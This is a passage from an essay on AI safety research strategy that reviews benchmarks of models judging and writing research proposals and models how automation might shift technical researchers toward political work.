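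*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether machines can do this judging too. Experienced researchers scored safety research proposals written by a model, first alone and then again after discussing disagreements with a partner. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt sure and rated one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the higher-rated proposal 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at carrying out long tasks on their own, scored near chance.

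With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Someone who guessed every answer would get 60 percent or more about one time in 30, so the best of several guessers could easily score that high. Other leading models scored near chance, which makes it more likely that Fable 5 was partly lucky and is a reason not to assume that a model good at other things will judge research well. But Fable 5 got 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is far worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A consistent mistake like that may be easier to correct than a complete lack of judgement.

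The human figure also depends on how it was measured. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they had talked and the judgements they felt unsure about were dropped, and to 77 percent when only the pairs with large gaps were kept. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the models never got to discuss anything, and the reply conceded that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the models couldn't search the web. People do seem to judge better than models at present, but mostly on the easy cases and after discussion.

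Models are also worse than people at writing proposals. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature available in 2025, and experts compared some of them with human papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The models' proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely they were to succeed. The models could pick up the tasks and methods a research community was working on, but they rarely proposed the concrete approaches its members later pursued.

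### What a researcher gives up

Automation could change which work a researcher should do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher can run 10 experiments or judge 10 proposals in a month. For the same money, machines can run 1,000 experiments or judge 5 proposals equally well. Judging one proposal means 200 fewer experiments if the machines do it, but only one fewer if the researcher does. The researcher should therefore judge proposals and the machines should run experiments, even if the researcher used to be the best experimenter in the field.

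Suppose the machines then become a hundred times better at judging. They can now judge 500 proposals, giving up two experiments for each. The researcher still gives up only one, so the researcher's comparative advantage is still in judging. But if 500 proposals are more than anyone can use, ten more are worth almost nothing, and the researcher might do more good in a political job, even as a mediocre lobbyist.

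The earlier illustration, in which k of ten technical people go into politics, can include this. Let A₀ be the alignment work that machines do by themselves, and let P₀ now include political work by machines as well as by outsiders. Then

value = √((A₀ + 4(10 − k)) × (P₀ + k))

and the best k is 5 + A₀/8 − P₀/2, as long as that lies between 0 and 10.

| Situation | A₀ | P₀ | Best number in politics |
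|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0 | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Machines do as much alignment work as all ten people could | 40 | 3 | 8 or 9 |
| Machines also do as much political work as all ten people could | 40 | 13 | 3 or 4 |

If machines can do research cheaply, most of the technical people move into political work. If machines can also do political work just as cheaply, those people all return to research. Everyone's skills are the same in all three rows.

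This assumes that machines work alongside people. If AI instead made each technical person ten times as productive at research, and did nothing without them, the best number in this model would stay at three or four, because the value of every option would rise in the same proportion. Under the milder assumption that the two kinds of work have diminishing returns but don't depend on each other, automation could even keep people in research. In the earlier example with no outside political work, two of the ten should have moved into politics. If their research became ten times as productive, none should, although the difference is very small (a value of 20 if nobody moves, against 19.97 if one person does). The agents that Chen and colleagues built look like independent workers, at least on problems with good tests. On problems without tests, people still seem to have to judge what the machines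 produce, which makes the machines more like a tool.

Automation could also make political work more valuable, regardless of how skilled people are at it. If misalignment gets easier to fix and power concentration doesn't, power concentration becomes a larger share of the remaining problem.

### When the lobbyists have AI too

AI can already do part of the political work, such as summarizing a bill, drafting testimony or finding inconsistencies in an opponent's argument. Someone has used it to read every submission to the UN's dialogue on AI governance. If AI lets each campaigner do the work of five, technical people have much less reason to join them, as in the table's last row.

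But politics is partly a contest, so if AI makes two opposing lobbies five times as productive, their efforts may largely cancel out, whereas two research teams with the same gain would produce five times as much research. The side with more money can also buy more AI help, which in 2026 would have favoured Leading the Future. In the model, P₀ would then rise by much less than AI's raw output, so more of the shift toward politics would remain.

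Automation would probably not shift technical researchers toward writing memos, since AI could produce those with very little human effort. Politicians would still have trouble finding what a machine can't give them, such as voters who will turn up, a long record of keeping confidences, or an expert with no stake in the answer. Few technical researchers can offer voters or a long record of keeping confidences. They can more easily offer disinterested expertise, provided they don't work for an AI company or own shares in one, but that condition rules out many people because the companies employ so many of the field's experts.
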